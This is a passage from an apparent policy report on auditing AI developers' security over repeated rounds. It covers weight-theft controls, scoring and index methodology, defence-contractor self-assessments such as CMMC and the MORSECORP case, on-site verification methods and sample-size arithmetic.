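Suppose a developer's weights fill 2 terabytes, and a hardware device limits data leaving the enclave to 100 kilobytes a second. Copying all the weights out would take about 231 days. A year later, the developer has a new model that fills only half a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 58 days. The device and its setting haven't changed, so the developer still meets a requirement to install it, but no longer meets a requirement that theft take at least 180 days.

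Outcome-based requirements leave room for new technology, but assessors need a way to measure the outcome. Another assessor can repeat the calculation above exactly. A simulated break-in is less repeatable because the result depends on the testers' skill and time, and a stronger team may get through defences that have improved. The requirement also has to define "infeasible" with a number. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet set bandwidth limits, so one developer could count a month as long enough while another insisted on ten years, or a developer could relax its own figure between audits.

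A repeated audit works best when it measures outcomes and also records the specific safeguards in use. The standard can set a numerical outcome and fix the test or calculation that measures it, while the assessor records which devices and settings were in place. The outcome can then be compared between audits even if the developer replaces one safeguard with another, and the records help to explain why an outcome got worse. The SL5 draft does something similar for shielded racks, which must meet a named specification "or equivalent", though each assessor then has to judge equivalence in the same way.

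### Averages and the easiest way in

Maturity levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but not necessarily equal steps, so averaging the ratings across controls can give unequal improvements the same weight. For example, an average counts a move from level 2 to level 3 in two-person approval, when software begins to stop people from copying weights without a second person, as one point. It counts the move from level 4 to level 5, when the company starts acting on its statistics, as one point too.

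The size given to the steps between levels can even determine whether a company appears to improve. Suppose two controls are both at level 3 in the first round. In the second, one has risen to 5 and the other has fallen to 2, so the average rises from 3 to 3.5. But if the standard's writers consider software enforcement, the step from level 2 to level 3, the most important, they might number the six levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0 to 5. The order of the levels and the assessor's findings stay the same, but the average now falls from 5 to 4.5.

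The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index averages ordinal grades. Seven reviewers give letter grades, which the institute converts to numbers on the US scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, then averages and converts back to a letter. In July 2026 OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI got an F with 0.65, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. Assigning slightly different numbers to the letters could have changed either grade, so the decimals are a better guide than the letters to how close a company was to a boundary.

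Even with equal steps, an average can hide a serious gap, such as the forgotten copy of the weights on a research server. Sorting the controls by attack route makes such a gap easier to see. The ratings in this example are invented:

| Attack route | Control | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen employee password | Multifactor login | 3 | 5 |
| Stolen employee password | Two-person approval for copies | 3 | 4 |
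| Break-in at the data centre | Guarded doors | 4 | 5 |
| Break-in at the data centre | Encrypted disks | 3 | 5 |
| Stolen contractor login | Background checks on contractors | 2 | 4 |
| Stolen contractor login | Limits on what contractors can reach | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **2.7** | **4.0** |

The average has risen by more than a level, but anyone who steals a contractor's login can still reach the weights. Better background checks on contractors don't prevent this, because someone else is using the login.

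The alternative is to report the weakest control on each attack route. In the first round, the three routes score 3, 3 and 1. In the second, they score 4, 5 and 1, so readers can see progress on two routes and none on the third. Finding the weakest control depends only on the order of the levels, so nobody has to decide how far apart they are.

This method can be too pessimistic. A burglar at the data centre has to get past the doors and then decrypt the disks, so good encryption may protect the weights even if the doors are weak. Where controls form independent layers, the assessor could report the strongest layer alongside the weakest, if testing shows that no single failure would disable both. RAND relies on similar reasoning when it asks for more independent layers at each of its higher levels.

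The list of routes has to stay fixed too. RAND's list of 38 is a convenient starting point, but an auditor would still have to decide which controls matter on each route and keep those decisions fixed along with the rest of the standard. A score set by the weakest control also changes slowly. A developer might improve thirty controls in a year and show no change on a route because one control lags behind. Publishing how many controls reached each level would show that progress without hiding the gap.

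### How the public indices changed

Public indices of AI companies show how much a change of standard can distort a trend. They rate what companies disclose or write down, not whether a control works, so even a perfectly consistent index wouldn't measure security.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) announced from the start that later editions would adjust the indicators. The second edition kept all 100, but the third changed nearly all of them:

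| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Indicators | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The original 100 | Public information collected by the researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The same 100 | Reports written by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Company reports for 7, the researchers' own search for 6 |

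The index's average score rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024 on the same questions. However, the index covered more companies in 2024, and companies had begun to write their own reports, each publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures are a real improvement in transparency, but a similar rise in a security audit could mean only that the company had produced more evidence.

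The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues present it as a reversal of the earlier progress, and some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. But more than half of the indicators were new, and the researchers had made some of the old ones stricter. They also scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, which received 14.

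The evidence had also changed again. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. The researchers searched for the missing information themselves with help from an AI agent. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the agent found information on an average of 13 indicators that the human team had missed, while the humans found information on 8 that the agent had missed. A company's score can therefore rise because the search tool improved, or fall because the company stopped submitting reports, even if its practices stay the same.

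The nine unchanged indicators are too few to establish a trend for the whole index. Finding out how much of the fall came from changes at the companies would require scoring the 2025 evidence on the 2024 indicators. Even then, the lost company reports would still be a problem.

One new indicator comes close to measuring security, because it records whether a company discloses how it prevents theft of its model weights. Eight of the 13 companies do. Wan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, which found that 11 of the 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House had published nothing about those commitments by the end of 2024. They credit the index with prompting some of the newer disclosures. But a company earns the point by describing its measures, even if those measures wouldn't prevent theft.

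The AI Safety Index changed much less between December 2025 and July 2026. Eight companies appear in both editions. Meta's grade rose, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. The two indicators added in July, on safety incidents and military use, belong to a domain called Current Harms. Reviewers give the whole domain a single grade, so readers can't tell how much the additions affected it unless the panel grades the domain again without them.

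The July edition also added Mistral, which came last. The eight returning companies average 1.39, but including Mistral lowers the average to 1.27. Anyone who tracked the industry's average without noticing the addition would mistake this 0.12 difference for a decline in the companies' own scores.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored documents in which twelve developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, including through information security. On 65 weighted criteria, the developers scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A developer that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 51%. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were present, not their quality, and they warn that practice may differ from the documents. A developer's score could therefore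 change when it adds or deletes a commitment, even if its practice stays the same.

Some developers weakened their commitments when they revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from a retreat without a change log and reasons for each change. They published their reasoning and supporting quotations for each of their own 780 ratings, which a later team could use to check whether it was applying the criteria the same way.

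### Scoring one round under both versions

When a standard has to change, the assessor can separate the effect of the new version from the company's progress by scoring one round under both. In the following invented example, the score is the percentage of control statements that the developer passes:

| Round | Version of the standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 60 |
| 2 | Old | 68 |
| 2 | New | 57 |

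The headline score falls by 3 points, from 60 to 57. On a like-for-like basis, under the old version, the developer has gained 8. The new version accounts for the other minus 11:

57 − 60 = (68 − 60) + (57 − 68)

−3 = 8 − 11

Someone who saw only the 60 and the 57 would conclude that the developer's security had declined, although it had improved by the only standard applied in both rounds. Scoring the second round twice needn't take much extra work, because a lot of the evidence will serve both versions. The main addition is checking, one last time, any controls that the new version has dropped.

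If the new version covers something important that the old one ignored, such as contractors' accounts, then its score of 57 describes the developer's current security better than the old version's 68. The 8-point gain shows only that the developer improved on what the first round examined. The report should publish both scores and explain how much of the 11-point drop between them came from new controls, from stricter thresholds and from the removal of controls that the developer used to pass.

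If the first team kept enough evidence, the second team can also score the first round under the new version. If that score is 51, the gain under the new version is 6 points instead of 8, because the developer made less progress on the controls that the new version covers. Rescoring often won't be possible, since the first team had no reason to collect evidence for controls that weren't yet in the standard.

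Later rounds can use the new version alone. If the third round scores 63, the developer has gained another 6 points since the second. Adding this to the earlier 8-point gain gives a rough total of 14, but a point may be harder to earn on the new scale. The published series should therefore mark where the version changed.

### New data centres and acquisitions

The same arithmetic works when the systems in scope change. Suppose the developer in the example opened a data centre before the second round. Under the new version, its original systems score 57, and all its systems together, including the data centre, score 52. The headline score has fallen by 8 points, from 60 to 52, through a gain of 8 on the original systems, a loss of 11 from the new version and a loss of 5 from the data centre. The data centre might have lowered the score by a different amount under the old version, so the report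 should state the order in which the assessor made the comparisons.

Rewriting a standard doesn't change a company's defences, but adding a poorly protected data centre that holds a copy of the weights gives attackers another way in. The loss of 5 points therefore reflects a real loss of security, and the developer shouldn't be allowed to dismiss it as a change in scoring method. If the data centre was already running in the first round but the assessor left it out, however, the drop means that the baseline was too high rather than that security declined.

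After an acquisition, the assessor can give the acquired company's systems their own baseline and report them separately until the next round, provided the systems stay separate. If the two companies have joined their login services, a password stolen at the acquired company may give an attacker access to the buyer's model weights, and the score for the original systems has to reflect that risk. The SL5 draft requires every facility on the protected network to meet all of its requirements, so one new site that misses a requirement would put the whole network out of compliance.

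Assessors should take the same care with systems that leave the scope. A developer deserves a higher score if it shuts down a poorly guarded research cluster and wipes its disks, because that closes off a route to the weights. Handing the cluster to a subsidiary with the weights still on it shouldn't raise the score, since this only shortens the list of systems to audit. The assessor should remove a system only after confirming that no copies of the weights remain there and that nobody can use its credentials to reach copies elsewhere. Until then, the system should stay in the audit and keep its rating.

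## Scoring by questionnaire and self-assessment

The cheapest way to rate a company against a scoring standard is to have it answer a questionnaire. Each control statement becomes a question, each possible answer is worth a number of points, and the score is the total. For two-person approval, the question might be "Does software stop anyone from copying model weights until a second person approves?" A developer could earn 2 points for "on every listed system", 1 for "on some" and 0 for "no". With forty such questions, the maximum score is 80.

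A security manager at the company might then answer most of the form, send the rest to other teams and pass the draft to an executive to sign. Any of these steps can introduce differences between the answers and the actual controls.

A wrong score doesn't always spoil a comparison between rounds. Let T be the score that the developer's controls deserve and E the amount by which its answers overstate it. The reported score in each round is T + E, so:

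reported change = (T₂ − T₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

If a developer overstates its score by 10 points in both rounds, its reported progress is still accurate, though both scores are too high. If the overstatement grows from 10 to 15 points, 5 points of the reported progress are false. The maximum score can also limit how much progress a developer can report. A developer that deserves 50 out of 80 but reports 78 can gain only 2 more points, however much its security improves.

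### Why the answers go wrong

Ambiguous questions leave the respondent to decide what they mean. "Do you require two-person approval for access to model weights?" might refer only to copying the weights, or also to running them in an experiment. A respondent who wants a good score will choose the easier reading, which raises the score in both rounds. The change between rounds stays accurate as long as the company uses the same reading. If a new employee reads the question differently, the score changes even though the company's security practices have not.

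People also describe the policy when the question is about practice, which biases both the score and its change between audits. Suppose a developer has a written two-person rule in the first round but installs the software to enforce it only before the second. If it answers "on every listed system" both times, its baseline score is too high and the improvement doesn't show. Another developer might write the rule between rounds and never enforce it, and its score would rise even though its practice hadn't changed.

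Sometimes respondents give wrong answers because they don't know about a gap. A head of security who has never heard of an old research server holding a copy of the weights will sincerely answer that every copy is protected. Ignorance usually raises the score, because nobody can report a gap they haven't found. It can also make an improvement look like a decline. If the company searches for stray copies before the second round and finds three, honest answers will lower its score even though it now knows where its weights are.

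Sales staff and lawyers may edit the answers before the developer submits the questionnaire. Sales staff want answers that win customers, which raises the score. Lawyers want answers that nobody can later prove false, such as "We restrict access in line with business need", which is almost impossible to score. Their caution can lower the result. These pressures would cancel out when two rounds are compared if they stayed constant, but a large contract, a lawsuit against a competitor or an application for cyber insurance, which often involves similar questions, can shift the answers in a single year.

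Copying the previous round's answers is tempting because it saves time. It can't affect the baseline, but it pulls the reported change towards zero, hiding both improvements and lapses. The second-round level is then wrong by the amount the controls have changed.

Companies also learn what earns points. After one round, a developer may know that it loses as many points for a missing policy document as for a missing isolated network, although the document takes an afternoon to write and the network takes a year to build. This learning has little effect on the baseline score, but later scores rise faster than security does until the developer has earned all the easy points.

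Better forms can reduce these errors. The assessor can ask about policy and practice separately, accept "don't know" as an answer, record who answered each question, and withhold the previous answers until the new ones are submitted. These steps do more to help honest respondents answer accurately than to stop dishonest answers.

### The defence contractor score

US defence contracting has tried self-assessment on a large scale. The Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Since 2016 the department has required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from NIST's Special Publication 800-171. From November 2020 they also had to submit a score to a government database,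 the Supplier Performance Risk System.

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A contractor that meets none of them loses 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

The weights make the score harder to interpret than a percentage. A contractor that meets 88 of the 110 requirements (80%) scores 0 if the 22 it misses are worth 5 points each. A gain of 18 points could come from fixing four serious gaps or eighteen minor ones. For a repeated assessment, the answers to the individual requirements are therefore more useful than the total.

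At first the department largely took contractors' word that they complied. In 2019 its Inspector General audited a sample of them and found that they did not consistently implement the requirements. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, list some of the gaps: no multifactor authentication, inadequate management of vulnerabilities, and poor protection of the sensitive information itself. The department responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance, and it simplified the programme after contractors complained about complexity and cost. The current version has three levels:

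| CMMC level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a government contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, every three years, or an accredited outside firm if the information is defence-related |
| 3 | The most critical sensitive unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 | The department's own assessors, every three years |

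At Levels 2 and 3, the contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies. The level a contractor needs depends on the information in its contract, so these are not maturity levels, despite the programme's name. A move from Level 1 to Level 2 may mean only that the contractor has won more sensitive work.

### The suspension of outside assessments

CMMC's second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have introduced outside assessments for many Level 2 contractors. On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended that phase and kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) attributes the suspension to government research suggesting that the requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work.

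The department cited Small Business Administration estimates that certification would cost a small company $593,800 if it needed an outside assessment and $388,600 if it could assess itself. By these estimates, self-assessment saves only about a third of the cost, presumably because much of the money goes toward meeting the requirements. According to GAO, the department estimated in 2021 that the assessments alone would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

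A memo of 3 September made the suspension binding. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that contracting officers had to remove requirements for third-party assessments from existing contracts and open tenders. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said a week later that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that compliance was a check at one point in time. She is right, but the same is true of a self-assessment, and nobody else has looked at its evidence.

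The department still uses some outside checks. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* describes enforcement during the pause as a mix of self-assessments and government-led evaluations. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

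The pause was still in place on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. One of them, Lyndon Lattie, said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems that would prevent it from passing. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, he also said the task force had concluded that marking sensitive information more clearly could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs. Clearer marking would also change the scope of later assessments.

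Some buyers still want outside assessments. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, a firm that carries out such assessments. Only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing their certification requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5% were undecided. This is indirect evidence about trust, since a prime contractor might keep the requirement because it expects the government to restore it. Redspin also has a commercial interest in the result.

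### Higher scores, less confidence

In May 2026, two months before the suspension, Merrill Research surveyed 302 defence contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells cybersecurity compliance services. MeriTalk (2026) gives the results for several years:

| Year | Average self-reported score | Extremely or very confident that their score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | |
| 2023 | −15 | |
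| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% |
| 2026 | 51 | 65% |

Only 67% of the 302 contractors had submitted a score, so the 2026 figures are based on about 200 companies. With a random sample of that size, chance could move the 65% by around 7 points either way, so it is unlikely to explain a fall of 24 points. The average score is less reliable evidence of improvement, because it could also rise if weaker contractors left defence work.

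One possible explanation for the fall in confidence is that contractors have knowingly inflated their scores. Contracts increasingly depend on compliance, which puts pressure on whoever fills in the form to report a high score. Among the contractors that had been through an outside assessment, 37% did not pass at the first attempt, even though nearly all of them had paid an adviser to help them prepare. David Schneer, Merrill's chief executive, called the gap between scores and confidence "the most striking finding this year" in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026), and said that measuring progress requires looking beyond the score.

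Contractors may instead have learned what the requirements mean. The share who found them very hard to understand fell from 52% to 40% in a year. Companies preparing for an outside assessment would also have learned how much evidence assessors expect. If so, the 94% who felt confident in 2024 may have been overconfident because they knew too little, and the 2026 scores could be more accurate despite the lower confidence.

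The rise in scores may account for part of the fall in confidence. A contractor needs much more evidence to be sure that it meets a requirement than to report that it doesn't. When the average score was −12, contractors were reporting many failures, which are easy to be confident about. An average of 51 depends on many more claims of success. Legal risk may also have lowered confidence, because the rule that put CMMC requirements into contracts took effect in November 2025 and gave executives more reason to worry about what they signed.

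The survey doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody checked the contractors' controls. A better test would compare each company's self-assessed score with an outside score from the same month, then repeat the comparison a year later. Contractors would be overstating their security more if the gap had widened, and becoming more realistic if it had narrowed while their confidence fell.

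CyberSheath benefits if contractors worry about compliance, so the survey's questions and emphasis deserve some suspicion, though its figures may be right. In Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026), CyberSheath's chief executive, Emil Sayegh, argues that any reform should keep "objective, verifiable assurance" that protections work. "Confidence" can also mean different things. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports rising confidence in its headline and covers both this survey and one by another vendor, Kiteworks.

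### MORSECORP

One contractor's self-assessment was wrong by most of the length of the scale. MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the US Army and Air Force under contracts that obliged it to meet all 110 requirements. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) sets out what the company admitted:

| Date | What happened | Score in the government database |
|---|---|---|
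| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP submits its own score | 104 |
| 2 May 2022 | It hires an outside consultant to look for gaps | 104 |
| 27 July 2022 | The consultant reports a score of −142 | 104 |
| 9 March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about the company's cybersecurity | 104 |
| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP submits a third party's score | 57 |
| October 2023 | It submits another | 82 |
| May 2024 | It submits another | 110 |

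The consultant found that MORSECORP had implemented about 22% of the 110 requirements, or roughly 24. Deterioration in the eighteen months between the two assessments is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because a fall of 246 points on a 313-point scale would be extraordinary and MORSECORP admitted that some of the requirements had gone unmet since January 2018. The consultant proposed 72 plans for fixing the gaps, of which 28 concerned only documentation, 13 were purely technical and 31 involved both.

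The company's score in the government database fell from 104 to 57 between 2021 and 2023, which suggested that its security had become worse. Scores from outside assessments rose from −142 to 57 in under eleven months, so anyone relying on the database would have got the trend backwards. Some of that 199-point rise may reflect newly written documents or a different assessor.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in place for more than ten months after learning of the −142. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* points out that MORSECORP corrected the score three months after the subpoena. The case began with a whistleblower, Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets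 private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of the money recovered. His share was $851,000.

In a more recent case, two contractors had no valid score. ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million without admitting liability. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports the government's allegation that consultants had found dozens of unmet requirements in 2018 and again in 2024. Those gaps would have produced scores of −59 and 21 if the companies had kept the written security plans needed to calculate a score. On those figures, security improved by 80 points in six years, but the government database would not have shown the improvement.

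These cases came to light because insiders sued, so they don't show how common such large errors are. They also don't establish that MORSECORP's score was a deliberate lie rather than the result of a careless assessment. Either way, the government could learn very little about the company's security from the score.

### When auditors checked other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards, to see what AI regulators could learn from them. They conclude that self-assessment alone is not enough, and that companies are less likely to comply fully without audits or other independent checks.

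Apart from defence, Mitch and colleagues' main example is HIPAA, the law that protects Americans' health information. In its early years, the health department relied mostly on organisations' self-assessments and rarely audited them formally except after a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample, it found "widespread noncompliance", and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. They don't give a failure rate, so the example shows that the self-assessments missed serious problems but not how far they overstated compliance. Self-assessed scores are easier to compare with outside ones in public health, where countries have rated themselves and then received outside evaluators.

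Outside checks can fail too. Mitch and colleagues describe tests of the scanning tools used to verify compliance with the payment card industry's security standard. Some of the tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The health department's Inspector General found in 2024 that the HIPAA audits covered too little to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

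Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't determine which regime produces the best security, because little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies are. Their evidence is strongest on whether companies follow the rules, which is also what a self-assessment is supposed to measure.

### What questionnaires are good for

Questionnaires can reach far more organisations than auditors can. HIPAA covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related businesses, but the number of investigators enforcing it fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and was 60 at one point. In March 2026, GAO found that the Defense Department had not worked out what to do if CMMC had too few private assessors.

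This argument is weaker for frontier AI developers than for their suppliers, because auditors could visit every leading developer. A developer may depend on hundreds of contractors and software companies, any of which could give an attacker a way in. Sending auditors to all of them every year would be impractical, but the developer could send them all the same questionnaire.

A fixed form also gives every respondent the same questions each year. Defence contractors have faced the same 110 requirements since 2016, so new questions can't explain the rise in their average score after 2022. But respondents can still copy answers and learn what earns points, and both become easier the longer the questions stay the same.

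False answers can also be expensive. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million because it had failed to promptly correct its self-assessed score after an outside assessment gave it a lower one. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind. In the ILC case, the government didn't allege any particular breach, so a company can be liable even if nothing has been stolen. Insiders have a financial reason to expose false scores, and they often know more than a visiting auditor could find out.

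The False Claims Act works here because contractors take government money on the condition that they meet the requirements. A developer that fills in a voluntary survey for a public index isn't claiming government money by doing so. To get the same effect, governments would have to write the questionnaire into their contracts with AI developers or otherwise make false answers illegal. Liability can also discourage companies from commissioning outside assessments, since the consultant's report became evidence against MORSECORP. Regulators could reduce that risk by treating a company leniently if it corrects its score soon after an assessor gives it a lower one.

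Questionnaires may be most useful for deciding where to inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to report performance indicators and security events, and it concentrates inspections on operators with repeated or serious problems. Two of the three AI security regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch start with a self-assessment and continue with audits. An auditor of an AI developer could read the answers first and spend more time on the systems where the developer admits a weakness, gives a vague answer or reports a sudden improvement.

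Some of the inspections should be random, however. If only bad answers bring a visit, companies have another reason to give good ones. Random checks also allow the auditor to estimate how much the developer is overstating its score. In this invented example, the auditor tests 20 of the controls that the developer claims to have:

| Round | Controls claimed, out of 100 | Passed, out of 20 tested | Estimated controls in place |
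|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 15 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 18 | 81 |

The developer reports a gain of 10 controls, but the estimated gain is 21, because its answers have also become more accurate. With only 20 tests in each round, the estimate for either round could easily be off by ten controls, so the auditor would need to test more controls before reporting the gain of 21 as progress.

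## Verifying controls on site

An auditor who picks 20 claimed controls at random must then check whether each one exists and works. Documents aren't enough, because a policy may describe software that nobody has switched on. The auditor therefore visits the developer, watches the systems in use and checks records from the months before. To measure change, a team returning a year later must be able to repeat the same checks.

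### Examine, interview and test

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) defines the three methods used in NIST's assessment procedures. Examining means reviewing or analysing something, such as a policy, a list of accounts or a log. Interviewing means discussing a control with the people who run or use it. Testing means exercising a control under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

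Documents go out of date, staff describe what they are supposed to do rather than what they do, and a test covers only one system at one moment. Using all three methods on the same control helps the assessor find discrepancies to investigate. If the policy requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, but an engineer describes a quicker process used on Fridays, the assessor should test the quicker process.

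The NIST procedures break each security requirement into statements that an assessor can find true or false. The three statements for privileged accounts, such as administrators' accounts, are that the organisation has decided which people or roles may hold them, that it restricts the accounts to those people or roles, and that the holders use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Assessors also use "other than satisfied" when they couldn't get enough information, so a repeated audit needs a separate "not shown" mark.

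The procedures also leave the assessor a lot of choice. They list possible documents, interviewees and mechanisms for each requirement, but Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number to check. One team could read the policy and interview an administrator, the next could test the software, and both would have followed the procedure. To keep the rounds comparable, the first team has to record exactly what it checked, and the second has to repeat those checks before adding its own.

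The US Defense Department's assessors fit all three methods into a week. Mason and Salmon's *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment Lessons Learned* describes the routine as of 2020. The contractor gets 30 days' notice. The visit opens with a briefing on Monday afternoon, the assessors work from Tuesday to Thursday, and they present preliminary results on Friday morning. The contractor then has 14 days to challenge them. The department assigns "high" confidence to a score only if its assessors have watched the controls at work over the contractor's shoulder, and "medium" if they have only read documents and discussed them.

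In May 2026, NIST published *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, whose procedures are closer to what an AI developer needs. The procedures accompany requirements for systems that state-backed attackers may target, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. However, they concern sensitive government information, so an assessor would still have to adapt them to model weights.

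### Three controls at an AI developer

The table shows how the three methods might apply to controls that matter for model weights and for containing a model under test.

| Control | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved people and programs can read the weights | The approved list, and the list of accounts that the storage system reports | Whoever grants access, and an engineer who recently changed teams | An account without approval tries to open a harmless file stored under the same rules |
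| Software blocks bulk copying out of the company and alerts staff | The settings, past alerts and what staff did about them | The people who receive alerts, including at night | The developer's staff try to send out a harmless dummy file of an agreed size |
| Test environments are cut off from the internet | The network settings and the list of exceptions | The engineers who set up tests, and whoever approves exceptions | A harmless program inside the environment tries to contact an address that the auditor controls |

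The most useful check on access to the weights is to compare the company's list of approved people and programs with a list of the accounts that have access, which an administrator produces while the assessor watches. Any account that appears only on the administrator's list is a finding. The comparison should include accounts used by software and AI agents, since an attacker who takes over one of those can read the weights too. The assessor should also record the number of accounts that can read the weights, because a drop from 400 in the first round to 60 in the second gives an attacker fewer accounts to target.

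Blocking a bulk copy of model weights and noticing the attempt need separate ratings. If nobody notices a blocked attempt, the thief can keep trying, and if the software only raises an alarm, the weights may be gone before anyone reads it. The assessor can test both by arranging an attempted copy with one or two senior managers, without telling the people who watch for alerts. The results include whether the software blocked the copy, whether an alert appeared and how many minutes passed before someone acted. Next year's team can compare response times directly if it uses the same file size and route. This test checks one control and is much narrower than a simulated attack, in which skilled testers look for any way in.

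The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed why test environments need to be isolated. To check the underlying requirement, an assessor following NIST's procedure, which is reproduced in a dataset on Hugging Face, determines whether the network denies traffic by default and allows it only by exception. The exceptions therefore need the closest attention, and each should have an owner, a reason and an end date. A failed attempt to reach one outside address shows only that one route was closed that day. The assessor has to examine the settings to cover the other routes, and uses the connection test to confirm that the settings take effect.

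### Design and operation

A control can pass every test on the day of the visit and still have been switched off for most of the year. NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems* makes this distinction in its test of whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

Accountants make the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which many technology companies commission to reassure customers about their security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, and an independent accounting firm issues the report. A Type I report gives the firm's opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the tests the firm carried out and any exceptions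 it found.

For two-person approval, a Type I assessor would read the rules and settings and might follow one request from start to finish. A Type II assessor would also check a sample of the year's copies to see whether a second person had approved each one beforehand. If an engineer switched off the approval software for an urgent release and forgot to turn it back on for three weeks, only the sample could reveal it.

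However, a control can work as designed all year and still be ineffective if the design is bad. For example, if the software lets an engineer approve a request a second time from another account of their own, every record will show two approvals even when one person gave both.

Moving from a Type I to a Type II report between rounds can make security appear to decline when it hasn't, as can any move to deeper access. Type II reports that cover only January to June each year leave half of every year unexamined, so each new period should begin where the last one ended. The company writes the system description at the front of the report, so readers should check that it includes the servers that hold the weights.

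### How many records to check

To judge operating effectiveness, the assessor needs a complete list of the events the control should have covered, such as every copy made of the weights in the past year. The approval software's log may omit copies that bypassed the software, so the assessor should compare the log with an independent source, such as the network's record of large transfers, before drawing a sample.

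If the assessor checks n randomly chosen records and finds no failures, the sample supports a limit on the true failure rate. When a proportion p of all records are failures, the chance that n random records all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p once that chance is no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| To show that the failure rate is below | Records needed, with no failures |
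|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If 5% of records fail, a random sample of 59 will contain no failures only 4.8% of the time. To allow one failure and still show a rate below 5%, the assessor needs a sample of 93, and should make that choice before looking at any records.

The formula assumes that the assessor picks each record at random from the whole period, recognises every failure, and samples only a small part of the list. Taking 59 records from a single week would show only how the control worked that week. For a short list, the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. If the list has 100 records, a sample of 45 with no failures is enough to show that fewer than five of the 100 are failures.

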